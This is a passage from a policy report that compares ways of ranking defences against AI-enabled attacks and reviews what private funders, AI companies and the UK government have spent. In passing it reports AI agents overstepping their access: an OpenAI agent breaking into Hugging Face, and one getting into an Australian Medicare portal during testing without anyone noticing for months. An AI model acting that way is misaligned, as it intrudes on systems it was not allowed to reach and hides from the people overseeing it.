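Staffing scores higher than the keys when the tests have equal weights, but if the funder counts agents and cost double, the keys lead by 45 to 44. Only the weights have changed, so the funder would have to justify them, and it is hard to say why cost should count exactly twice as much as speed.

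A worse problem with adding scores is that the poster ties with the keys. The poster stops no attacks, but it scores well because it goes up in a day, costs almost nothing and doesn't require identifying anyone. Speed and low cost matter only if a defence works. It is better to estimate how much harm each defence prevents over the planning period and divide that by its cost, which gives the poster a score of zero. The first four tests help to estimate the harm prevented.

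Pass-or-fail gates also rule out the poster. The funder sets a minimum for certain tests and drops any defence that falls below it, however well it does on the others. *Comparative Analysis and Framework Evaluating Mimicry-Resistant and Invisible Web Authentication Schemes* (2017) does something similar with nine of the security properties. A scheme that has eight of them but fails to resist unlimited guessing still ranks near the bottom.

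It makes sense to exclude a defence for failing a single test only if that failure makes it nearly useless. Robustness to agents is such a test, since a defence that agents defeat offers little protection against advanced AI. Based on the verdicts above, this rule would exclude security questions and voice checks, liability that falls only on the attacker, and staff without software. Defences should not be excluded for lack of breadth, because another defence can cover what a narrow one misses. A minimum score of three on every test would therefore be too strict, as it would exclude the device-bound keys for being narrow.

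Bonneau and colleagues considered a "fatal" rating for such cases, including two schemes that took two or three minutes per login. They decided against it because many properties had no clear threshold for "fatal". A speed gate has the same problem. If the limit is 36 months, a defence that takes 37 months fails completely, and the right limit depends on the planning horizon.

The least controversial method is to remove dominated options. An option is dominated if another scores at least as well on every test and better on at least one. This method needs no weights, but it seldom removes much. If scores were random and unrelated, one of any two options would beat the other on all five tests about once in 16 pairs. With the 25 properties Bonneau used, it would happen about once in 17 million pairs. Real scores aren't random, but the arithmetic helps explain why none of Bonneau's 35 schemes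 dominated the password. Even staff with good software don't dominate staff without it, because a shared tool can fail everywhere at once.

### Choosing between two futures

All these methods treat each defence's score as fixed, but some defences do well in one future and badly in another. Suppose future attackers are either mostly traceable or mostly untraceable, and each defence has the following invented value in each case. The regret of a choice is how much less value it has than the best choice for the future that occurs.

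| Defence | Value if traceable | Value if untraceable | Expected value if traceability is 70% likely | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | 9 | 1 | 6.6 | 5 |
| Authentication | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 3 |
| Staffing | 5 | 6 | 5.3 | 4 |

Liability has the highest expected value. But if attackers turn out to be untraceable, liability yields 1 and staffing yields 6, so a funder who chose liability has a regret of 5. Authentication is never more than 3 behind the best choice, so a funder who wants the smallest worst-case regret would choose it.

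The two methods agree when traceability is somewhat less likely. Liability has the highest expected value only if the chance is above 57 per cent. Authentication leads between 50 and 57 per cent, and staffing leads below 50. The ranking therefore depends heavily on what "traceable" means, because investigators may trace a theft to a foreign state that no court can force to pay. If there is a 70 per cent chance of tracing attackers and a 75 per cent chance that those traced can be made to pay, liability has about a 53 per cent chance of working, and authentication also has the highest expected value.

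A large foundation can ignore regret if its grants are unrelated, since good and bad luck will average out over hundreds of them. But if the grants all depend on whether attackers are traceable, they will succeed or fail together, just as an insurer whose customers share one AI provider can face many claims at once.

The regret test ignores how likely each future is, so it still favours authentication when traceability is 99 per cent likely and liability has an expected value of 8.9 against 6.0. Its result can also change when an option that the funder would reject is added. Suppose a fourth defence is worth 0 if attackers are traceable and 10 if they aren't. Its largest regret is 9, so nobody would choose it. But it raises the best available score in the untraceable future, which increases authentication's largest regret to 5 and leaves staffing's at 4, so staffing now wins.

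Splitting the money may be better than funding only one defence. If benefits were proportional to spending, a funder could put two-sevenths of the money into liability and the rest into authentication, which would reduce the largest regret from 3 to about 2.1. That assumption roughly holds for security key grants, but not for a liability statute, because part of a statute is worth nothing.

I would use regret mainly as a check on expected value. If the same defence ranks first under both methods, the funder can stop arguing about probabilities. If the top choice differs, I would find out which probability causes the difference.

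### Objections to ranking at all

A ranking values each defence separately, but defences affect one another. Liability creates demand for insurance, because a firm that may have to pay damages wants cover. Insurance makes liability more useful, because a victim can collect from the insurer when the firm cannot pay.

Suppose staffing alone is worth 4, liability 2 and insurance 1, but liability and insurance together are worth 7. A funder who can afford two defences and picks the two with the highest individual values gets staffing and liability, worth 6. Liability and insurance would be the better pair, even though insurance ranks last.

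Bengio and colleagues give a physical example of such dependence. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly. Flights were still delayed because airline employees couldn't get to work by road or rail, so spending more on runways would not have helped.

Defences can also weaken each other. Bonneau and colleagues suggest, as a starting point, that two login checks used together have every security property that either has, but only the conveniences they share. But they cite an experiment in which people chose much weaker passwords once they knew a second check protected the account.

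Another objection is that a ranking usually compares whole defences, while a funder decides where to spend the next pound. In this example, each column shows how much harm, in millions of pounds, another £1 million prevents.

| Defence | First £1m | Second £1m | Third £1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Staffing | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The first million spent on authentication prevents more harm than the first million spent on staffing. However, spending all £3 million on authentication prevents £14 million of harm, while spending £1 million on authentication and £2 million on staffing prevents £20 million. If somebody else has already paid for the first million of authentication, staffing should come first.

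The weakest-link objection says that strengthening one part of a system may achieve nothing while another part stays weak. Whether this is true depends on how the parts connect. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, distinguish steps that an attacker must all complete from routes that are alternatives. If the steps have independent chances of success *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of completing them all is

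*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

If an attacker can try several independent routes, with chances *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂)…(1 − *P*ₙ)

A defender needs only one strong barrier to block a single route of attack. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting into a network, a 50 per cent chance of then reaching the database and a 40 per cent chance of then getting the data out, the attack succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Halving any of the three chances reduces this to 5 per cent, so the defender should halve the one that is cheapest to halve.

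When an attacker has alternative routes, the most weakly defended ones matter most. Suppose an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of getting into a bank account through the login and a 30 per cent chance through account recovery.

| What the bank improves | Attacker tries both routes | Attacker must choose one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 30% |
| Login, to 1% | 31% | 30% |
| Recovery, to 1% | 21% | 20% |
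| Both, to 1% | 2% | 1% |

An attacker who can try only one route, perhaps because a failed attempt alerts the bank, picks recovery. Better keys then achieve nothing until the bank also fixes recovery. A ranking that puts keys first and recovery fifth would therefore waste the money spent on keys if the budget ran out after the fourth item.

Budgets force a ranking despite all these objections. An agency with £10 million that declines to rank will still fund some defences and not others, and it will probably choose those it funded last year or those with the best lobbyists. An explicit ranking at least lets other people find the mistakes.

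This reply justifies a ranking, but not one that treats the four defences as separate products. A funder can answer most of the objections by ranking packages, such as keys together with safer recovery, and asking what the next million would add to each. Even ten variants allow 45 pairs, so in practice the funder would compare only packages where one part clearly depends on another.

### Where scores could come from

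Expert surveys could help rank defences, but the largest recent one covered risks instead. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI, each giving probabilities only for risks in their own field.

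The experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. For weapons and cyberattacks, their average estimate was 21 per cent if organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and 12 per cent if they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

The difference of nine percentage points is not a reliable measure of the value of resilience, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the second future short. One expert may have imagined stricter liability and another more security staff. They also cannot tell whether the risks that fell most are easier to reduce or just started higher. They did not ask which measures work or what those measures cost, so the study covers the importance of each risk but not its tractability. They propose a separate Delphi study of mitigations.

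Such a study could ask each expert for the expected loss with and without a particular defence, at a stated budget. Experts on AI risk may overestimate catastrophes, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, but an expert who doubles every loss estimate for a given risk still ranks the defences against it in the same order. Favouritism towards particular defences would distort the ranking more. Bonneau and colleagues found that inventors of login schemes often rated them optimistically and left out properties on which they did badly. Insurers should therefore not be the only experts who rate insurance.

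Quantitative risk models divide the question into smaller ones. Murray and colleagues estimate annual loss by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, how often each attacks in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. If 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed and each success costs £500,000, the annual loss is £10 million.

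Liability that deters criminals reduces the number of attackers, authentication reduces their chance of success, and repair teams reduce the damage. Insurance changes none of these factors unless its conditions make customers safer. A defence that halves any one factor saves £5 million on its own, but two defences that halve different factors save only £7.5 million together. Liability and insurance have the opposite effect, as they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Ranking defences one at a time misses both effects.

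Models of this kind can also be used to find bottlenecks, the steps that most limit an attack's success. Suppose an attack has three steps that each succeed 90 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 5 per cent of the time, so 3.6 per cent of attacks succeed. If AI makes one of the easy steps certain to succeed, the figure rises to about 4 per cent. If AI raises the hard step's success rate to 50 per cent, it rises to 36 per cent. Defenders should therefore focus on keeping that step hard.

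The first results do not favour one defence. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, and in seven of them the AI systems of the time increased the expected harm. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the nine models. AI helped most with getting into a system, running malicious code and causing the damage, but how much it helped varied widely within each of these steps.

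They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. Their experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't go below zero or above one. Liability works mainly by discouraging attackers, so its score would be less certain than a score for authentication. The method is also slow, since one model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

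Indicators take less work because governments already collect many of them. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* sorts them into a society's vulnerability to harm, its capacity to cope immediately after harm occurs, and its capacity to adapt in the longer term. For cyberattacks, its indicators include the supply of security professionals and how quickly organisations install updates. It has none for liability or insurance, so it could not rank all four defences.

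A trial applied such indicators to Australia. Only 15 per cent of government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024, which identifies something to improve. The number of security professionals was harder to measure, so the trial instead used the country's 1.8 million software developers on GitHub, although most developers are not security staff. The trial gave Australia no overall score, partly because there was no baseline for how much resilience is enough. Even a perfect count of security staff would show only whether a country has few of them, not how much harm another hundred would prevent.

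*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* applies the framework to companies that deploy AI agents and tries it on Microsoft's public documents. Such documents are easy to obtain, but they describe what a company offers, which customers may not use. The paper also raises the concern that "resilience" could become an empty buzzword that companies use to pass responsibility to everyone else.

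These defences are hard to rank because few people have measured whether they work against AI. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work in an AI context, and said that many were at an early stage or had never been systematically evaluated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that it is hard to prepare for unknown future incidents. It suggests that work on the cyber threats that followed Claude Mythos will help defenders prepare for later generations of models.

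The evidence has improved since February, though unevenly. The evaluation of British bank refunds and the comparison of firms with and without early access to Mythos Preview measured real outcomes. Nothing comparable exists for agent identifiers or for insurance against AI losses. Scores also go out of date. *A Review of Password-less User Authentication Schemes* (2023) raised some of Bonneau's ratings for fingerprint logins because the technology had improved, and a voice check that deserved a good score in 2012 may not deserve one now.

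A funder can pay for better evidence before choosing, and the example with two futures puts an upper limit on the value of that evidence. With a study that showed in advance whether attackers will be traceable, the funder would choose liability if they will be and staffing if not, for an expected value of 8.1. The best choice without the study is worth 6.6, so the study is worth at most 1.5, almost a quarter of the value of the defence itself. If the funder were already 99 per cent sure that attackers would be traceable, the study would be worth only 0.05.

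## How private funders and AI companies have ranked the defences

None of the main private funders has published a ranking of authentication, liability, insurance and defensive staffing. Their funding announcements and published rules for choosing problems or technologies give some idea of their priorities.

### The rules funders state

Coefficient Giving, a large American grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, chooses its fields by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how much harm a problem does, neglectedness is how little other people spend on it, and tractability is how much progress more spending would bring. The careers charity 80,000 Hours uses a version that multiplies three fractions:

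benefit per extra pound = (benefit / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in spending) × (% increase in spending / extra pound)

The fractions stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Suppose fraud costs a country £1 billion a year, so solving 1 per cent of the problem saves £10 million. Banks spend £100 million on secure logins, and each 1 per cent added to that spending solves 0.2 per cent of the problem. An extra £1 million therefore saves £2 million. They spend only £5 million on safer account recovery, where each 1 per cent added solves 0.02 per cent of the problem. But an extra £1 million increases that budget by 20 per cent, so it solves 0.4 per cent of the problem and saves £4 million.

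Both defences address the same fraud, so importance doesn't affect the comparison. The rule covers cost and adds neglectedness, which is not one of the five tests. It does not cover whether agents defeat a defence, how long deployment takes or whether anyone must identify the attacker. A careful grant-maker would consider all three when estimating tractability, but one who relied on past results could easily give voice checks a good score.

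Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues proposed in *Differential Technology Development* (2022) that funders and governments bring forward technologies that reduce risk and, where necessary, delay those that increase it. A technology can reduce risk by making a dangerous technology safer, protecting people from it, or replacing it while providing similar benefits.

This is close to the deployment test, because it would shorten deployment time and lengthen warning time. But liability and insurance are not technologies, so a funder who applied the rule literally might overlook them, even though liability law can change which technologies companies build.

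Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. He wants to speed up technologies that favour defenders, especially those that work without a central authority deciding who is good and who is bad. Unlike sanctions, a device-bound key meets that condition because a website can check the signature without judging the person. In a January 2025 follow-up, he also supported liability, particularly for the users of AI, but did not compare it with the other inherited defences.

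| Rule | Autonomous agents | Speed | Many domains | Attribution | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance, neglectedness, tractability | No | No | Only through importance | No | Yes, as benefit per extra pound |
| Differential technology development | No | Yes, as the order of arrival | No | No | Partly, as benefits lost through delay |
| Defensive acceleration | No | Partly, as faster work on defences | Yes, as a list of fields to cover | Partly, as a preference for defences that need no judge | Partly, as lost freedom |

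None of the three rules directly covers autonomous agents. This is understandable for importance, neglectedness and tractability, which funders also use to choose between causes such as malaria and farm animal welfare. The omission matters more for rules that people now apply to AI.

Companies also use these phrases loosely. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* puts its plan to give vetted biodefence developers access to a specialised model under a heading about "defensive acceleration". The plan favours defenders, but it lacks the decentralisation that Buterin wanted because OpenAI decides who counts as a defender.

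### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, held a stake in the company valued at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. It started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year.

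In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, promised at least $1 billion over the following year for health, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. That is 0.6 per cent of the foundation's assets. American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent a year, but the OpenAI Foundation is not classed as one. It also has to find buyers for its shares before it can spend their value.

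Taylor said the resilience programme would begin with biosecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on children and young people. By June 2026, Zaremba, who runs the programme, had added cybersecurity as a fourth area. Zaremba does not explain the change, but Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April because of the model's hacking ability.

Zaremba bases the argument for the programme on the history of fire and electricity. Cities burned until people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes. Early electricity caused fires and killed workers and bystanders. It became safe through insulated wires, circuit breakers, a national code and independent testers such as Underwriters Laboratories. Zaremba concludes that no general-purpose technology ever became safe on its own, and that society needs many layers of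 protection.

These examples cover more of the inherited defences than the programme does. A fire department, for instance, is a form of defensive staffing. Underwriters Laboratories began in the 1890s with money from fire insurers, who wanted to know which electrical equipment was likely to start fires in the buildings they covered, yet Zaremba's essay does not mention insurance or liability. The analogy also leaves out attackers who adapt, such as criminals who use AI agents to look for gaps in a defence. A building code keeps working against ordinary fires because they don't adapt to it.

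The four areas are kinds of risk and do not rank defences, but within them Zaremba expresses preferences that resemble some of the tests. Zaremba favours pathogen-agnostic measures, which is a preference for breadth. Zaremba also stresses speed, because societies took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades for electricity, and he thinks they have only years for AI. The plan to concentrate cyber grants on organisations with few resources is closer to neglectedness, because large companies can pay for their own protection.

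In June, Zaremba said the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) reported that month that the money had not yet been paid out. In October, Zaremba's essay was still the latest item on resilience on the foundation's website. In November, the recent announcements on its news page covered communities, cities, health data and farming, but not the grant recipients.

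One recipient, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has announced that it received $17.2 million to speed up its search for new pathogens. It collects wastewater and nasal swabs and reads the genetic material in them without choosing in advance which pathogens to look for.

SecureBio takes 14 days from collecting a sample to producing a result that health authorities can act on. It plans to cut this to three days within a year, mostly by transporting samples faster, automating laboratory work and reorganising its data processing. It will also extend nasal sampling to three more cities and pay outsiders to look for ways round its detection system.

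If an outbreak doubles every five days, authorities who learn of it 11 days earlier will find about 4.6 times fewer people infected. That could allow them to trace contacts instead of closing schools, but only if the system samples enough people to detect the outbreak and somebody acts on the warning.

SecureBio also assesses the biological risks of AI models, including OpenAI's. It says that the grant can pay only for detection, that its evaluation team has separate leadership and budgets, and that the foundation doesn't limit what it publishes. These arrangements prevent direct control but don't remove the incentive to please a generous donor, so readers of SecureBio's evaluations should know about the grant.

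The foundation's later awards mostly went to work outside the four defences. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. In October, *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) named 163 non-profit organisations that will share $50 million for community services, the arts and journalism.

The OpenAI Foundation may also have approved unannounced resilience grants. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on its tax filing, the foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments in the eight months before December and paid out several hundred million. Its larger announced programmes from those months, including the $130 million for resilience, total about $665 million.

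### What OpenAI's billion dollars consists of

In September 2026, OpenAI, the company, made a separate and much larger commitment to cyber defence. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access to OpenAI's cyber models, training, technical support and partnerships. The programme gives priority to water companies, electricity grids, state and local governments, smaller banks, charities and the maintainers of open-source software. It starts in the United States, and OpenAI intends to extend it to partner countries.

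OpenAI wants defenders to use up the US$1 billion it has committed within six months, because it expects AI-enabled attacks to become far more common over that period. It had also faced more scrutiny since its own agent broke into Hugging Face in July (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026), which gave it another reason to act quickly.

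Much of OpenAI's $1 billion is credit for its own products, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. A water company could not spend that credit on anything else. OpenAI has not said how much of the total pays for training and support.

Credit is harder to value than cash. Suppose OpenAI announces a gift of $100,000 of credit to a water company. The computing might cost OpenAI $30,000, and the water company might have paid at most $50,000 for it. The water company may also become a paying customer when the credit runs out.

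Users may still have to pay for subsidised access. A week after the announcement, OpenAI offered verified government bodies one tier of Daybreak at half price and let them request the more powerful tier at the standard price. If half-price access counted towards a commitment of this kind, the company would receive $1 million in sales for every $1 million of subsidy.

Staff shortages limit how much credit can help. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that operators of critical infrastructure have long lacked the budget, people and time to improve their defences. Suppose the model finds 200 flaws in a water company's systems, and its one technician can safely test and install five fixes a week. After six months, 70 flaws are still open. More credit would add to the list, but a second technician working at the same pace would allow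 the company to fix all 200 within those six months.

OpenAI accepts part of this argument, saying that access is useful only if defenders have training and support. It has started a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which shares threat warnings with thousands of American public bodies and helps them respond to incidents. The pilot is the part of the commitment that comes closest to paying for staff, as it gives an initial group of water companies and public bodies guided training and direct help with fixing flaws.

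OpenAI had tried the approach on a smaller scale after attacks on American water systems, offering the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credit, Daybreak access and technical help. OpenAI reported that their teams found flaws, developed fixes and checked them while the water kept running. This is encouraging, but OpenAI supplied the tools and didn't report how many flaws remained.

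OpenAI also favours credits in an older programme. According to Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, the programme began as a $1 million initiative to develop and measure AI tools for defenders. In February 2026, OpenAI redirected it towards "large-scale deployment of our models" and committed $10 million in credits.

### Anthropic's programme for defenders

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. It gave access to the large technology firms and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* confirms that Anthropic made the donations.

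In August, Anthropic added a fund for open-source software. *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, describes the fund as $35 million in credits. Including this fund, Anthropic has offered about $34 in credits for every dollar it donated.

The evidence for these credits is better than for most of the spending described here, thanks to Mosk's study. But Mosk studied large firms with capable security teams. A volunteer who maintains an open-source library at weekends may gain less from a longer list of flaws, so the $4 million could matter more than its size suggests. Open-source software also suffers from free-riding, so private buyers are unlikely to fill the gap.

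### Coefficient Giving and smaller sources

Coefficient Giving mostly gives cash and has funded biosecurity for years. Five grants on its older list, Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, range from $250,000 to $6.53 million and total $16.3 million. Recipients include SecureBio, the Council on Strategic Risks and Blueprint Biosecurity. Most of these grants support fellowships, policy work or an organisation's general costs, so they are hard to assign to any one of the four defences.

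SecureBio says that Coefficient Giving also helped it expand wastewater sequencing before the OpenAI Foundation's grant. Jacob Trefethen, who runs the OpenAI Foundation's health programme, previously directed more than $500 million in grants at Coefficient Giving. Inside Philanthropy reports that he described that work as funding neglected problems where a dollar does the most good.

Some donors pay for staff in government. Coefficient Giving, for example, has supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical knowledge in American government offices and think tanks. These fellows may help write a liability law or a security rule, but they do not detect attacks or repair systems, so this spending is not defensive staffing in the sense used here.

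Liability research depends partly on donations to bodies such as LawAI. Donors usually fund the whole organisation, including its work on other legal questions, so it is hard to tell how much goes to liability. A small round of grants from OpenAI may include some relevant work. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced awards to 14 independent projects on economic opportunity and resilience, following up the company's own policy proposals. Scientific American reports that OpenAI committed $1 million to what appears to be the same round, an average of about $71,000 per project. One recipient, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is working on the misuse of AI in biology.

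AI companies and charities have also pooled money for safety research and evaluations of AI models, which complement resilience but are not one of the four defences. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several donors.

Insurance and authentication have attracted investors rather than donors. AIUC, which insures AI agents, raised $15 million in 2025. World, an identity project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's eyes and issues a commercial form of the personhood credentials discussed earlier. It sold $135 million of its cryptocurrency tokens to two investment firms, also in 2025.

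Investors have also funded biological defence. The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a month after backing the biosecurity software company Valthos. OpenAI owns part of these companies and will profit if they succeed. A profitable defence can keep growing after the first investment runs out, but it may never reach clinics that cannot afford it.

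### How much each defence received

The table separates promises of cash from credits, cash awards and investments. It counts the health, jobs and community programmes separately so that they do not make spending on resilience look larger. An award is a grant made or assigned to particular recipients, even if the funder will pay it in instalments.

| Category | Cash promised, recipients not public | Credits and support promised | Cash awarded | Investment |
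|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | None found | None found | None found | $135m |
| Liability | None found | None found | No separate figure | None found |
| Insurance | None found | None found | None found | $15m |
| Defensive staffing | None found | Up to $1,146m | $21.2m | None found |
| Research on biosecurity, model safety and policy | $10m | No figure | $17.3m | $15m |
| Health, jobs and communities | $350m | None found | $225m | None found |
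| Resilience, not yet divided | Over $130m | None found | None found | None found |

The first four rows show money for the inherited defences, and the others show money that fits none of them or that nobody can yet classify. All the totals are minimums, especially those for investment. Companies that sell ordinary login tools or business insurance have raised far more than these totals, but not as a response to advanced AI.

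The $1,146 million for defensive staffing is the least certain figure. It combines the credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, and covers tools as well as people, though probably mostly tools. The cash consists of the grant to SecureBio and Anthropic's donations. SecureBio's staff detect disease outbreaks, not computer intrusions, so limiting the category to cybersecurity would leave only $4 million of the cash.

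On these figures, defensive staffing received about $54 in promised credits for every dollar of cash awarded. The ratio would fall to between 7 and 9 if the OpenAI Foundation spent all of the $130 million on staffing, but this is unlikely because the programme also covers young people and model safety. Valuing the credits at their cost to the companies would lower the ratio further.

### Do funders apply anything like the five tests?

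The funding totals partly fit the idea that funders apply these criteria. The combination of staff and good software did well on most of the criteria and received nearly all the money that can be assigned to one of the four defences. Lawsuits against attackers did poorly, and no funder paid for them. OpenAI's six-month deadline and SecureBio's three-day target are both about speed, and a pathogen-agnostic system is broad within its field.

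The lack of funding for device-bound keys is harder to explain. They did well on the tests for agents and attribution, yet none of the grants described here buys them. At $50 a pair, keys for 344,000 hospital workers would cost $17.2 million, the same as SecureBio's funding. Hospitals would also have to install the keys and make account recovery safer. A funder might have rejected keys because they are narrow in scope or slow to deploy, but none has said so.

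Another explanation is that funders pay for what grants can buy. This explanation fits liability laws well, because a legislature has to pass them and American tax law limits how much charities may lobby. It also explains why little charitable money has gone into insurance, since an insurer needs capital it can hold for years and investors will supply that capital for a profit.

But grants can pay for several defences that have received little funding. Google promised in 2023 to give away 100,000 security keys to people at high risk, and its charitable arm has paid for university clinics where students help local organisations improve their security. Donors could pay for a second technician at the water company in the same way. Shared records of AI incidents and research on liability are also ordinary uses of a grant, and they cost much less than $1 billion.

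Self-interest better explains the form of the companies' gifts. OpenAI and Anthropic give mainly their own products, which cost them less than the announced value and may bring in customers. Daybreak credits pay only for OpenAI's tools, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's community grants let recipients choose any company's tools, or none. An AI company that wanted only to help a water utility could give it cash to spend on software or staff.

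Credits also have an innocent explanation. Access to a restricted model may be the most useful thing an AI company can give, because nobody else can supply it and defenders have only a short time to use it. Mozilla's experience with Mythos Preview supports this. The argument is weaker for the mainline models OpenAI already sells, and weaker still for organisations with nobody to install the fixes.

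Self-interest explains the choice of fields less well. Coefficient Giving gives cash and sells no AI models, though its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving also chose biosecurity long before the OpenAI Foundation did. The two funders have different interests but support the same organisation for similar work, which suggests that they also share a view of where more money would help.

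The OpenAI Foundation's independence is harder to judge. Inside Philanthropy reported in June that all but one of the foundation's directors also had a vote on the company's board. The foundation also has a financial reason to avoid the subject of strict liability for developers, which could reduce the value of the shares that pay for its grants. The foundation's grant to SecureBio is evidence against a purely commercial motive, because it pays for laboratory work that does not depend on OpenAI's products.

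None of these announcements lists the options the funder rejected or estimates how much harm each option would prevent for the same money, so none shows that the funder applied anything like the five tests. SecureBio's grant has the clearest measure of success, a fall from 14 days to three. SecureBio says the work will also give other funders a better idea of what a larger system would cost and achieve.

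## How governments have ranked the defences

Unlike private funders, governments can make banks refund fraud victims, require hospitals to protect their logins, or promise to pay insurers after a disaster. None of the governments discussed below has published a ranking of the four defences, but four signs show roughly what each puts first.

| Sign | What it shows well | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
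| Money | Staff, tools and research | Liability costs a treasury very little |
| Binding law | Liability and compulsory login checks | Nobody may enforce the law |
| Staff | Defensive staffing, and the ability to enforce laws | Funded posts may be empty |
| Order of action | What ministers consider urgent | Ministers may start with whatever is quickest |

Government budgets are easy to find, but they badly understate the importance of liability rules. Suppose a government spends £50 million on security keys and £2 million on administering a law that makes firms pay victims £200 million a year. The keys would look 25 times as important as the law if judged by spending, although the law moves four times as much money as the keys cost. Britain's bank refund rule, for example, costs payment firms tens of millions of pounds a year and the Treasury almost nothing.

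### The United Kingdom

On 12 October 2026, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced a package of measures against the risks of advanced AI. The most developed part uses leading AI models to find flaws in the government's own systems, which is a form of defensive staffing supported by better software. Narayan told Parliament that two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The government is now extending the programme.

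The time a flaw stays open is a better measure of how much harm the work prevented than a count of flaws, because one serious flaw can matter more than a hundred trivial ones. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Narayan as saying that a central monitoring service had helped to cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. If attackers need ten days to exploit a weakness, that change reduces a department's exposure from 40 days to none, and if they need one day, from 49 days to seven. Narayan credited the monitoring service, so the improvement is not evidence that the newer AI models work.

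The other measures were less advanced. Narayan promised a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, but the written statement only commits officials to developing plans and gives no budget or staff numbers. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments normally prepare for. Such a team could be useful even when nobody intended an attack, as in the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face.

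Narayan was also considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. As introduced in November 2025, the bill would extend security duties to more companies, including those that run other organisations' computer systems. They would have to give regulators an initial report within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident. Regulators could fine them up to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The fines would not go to the victims, so they are not liability in the sense used here.

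The possible changes include reporting of near misses and protection against AI systems that escape human control. Near-miss reports could help regulators and also insurers, which have few records of AI accidents. But Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that mandatory reporting will depend on which organisations it covers and how the law defines an incident. Baker also wants firms to monitor their agents, because a firm can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI's agent got into a portal of Australia's Medicare system during testing, and it took months for anyone to detect and disclose this. Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells identity software, called for kill switches for agents to be considered in the bill. Both companies might gain customers from such rules, but Baker's objection is still sound.

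In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) argued for the package mainly by recalling that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when Britain appointed inspectors to enforce them. At first there were four inspectors for thousands of mills. The example is a good argument for giving regulators expert staff, but a weaker one for putting staff ahead of liability, because victims can enforce liability themselves through the courts if they can get the evidence.

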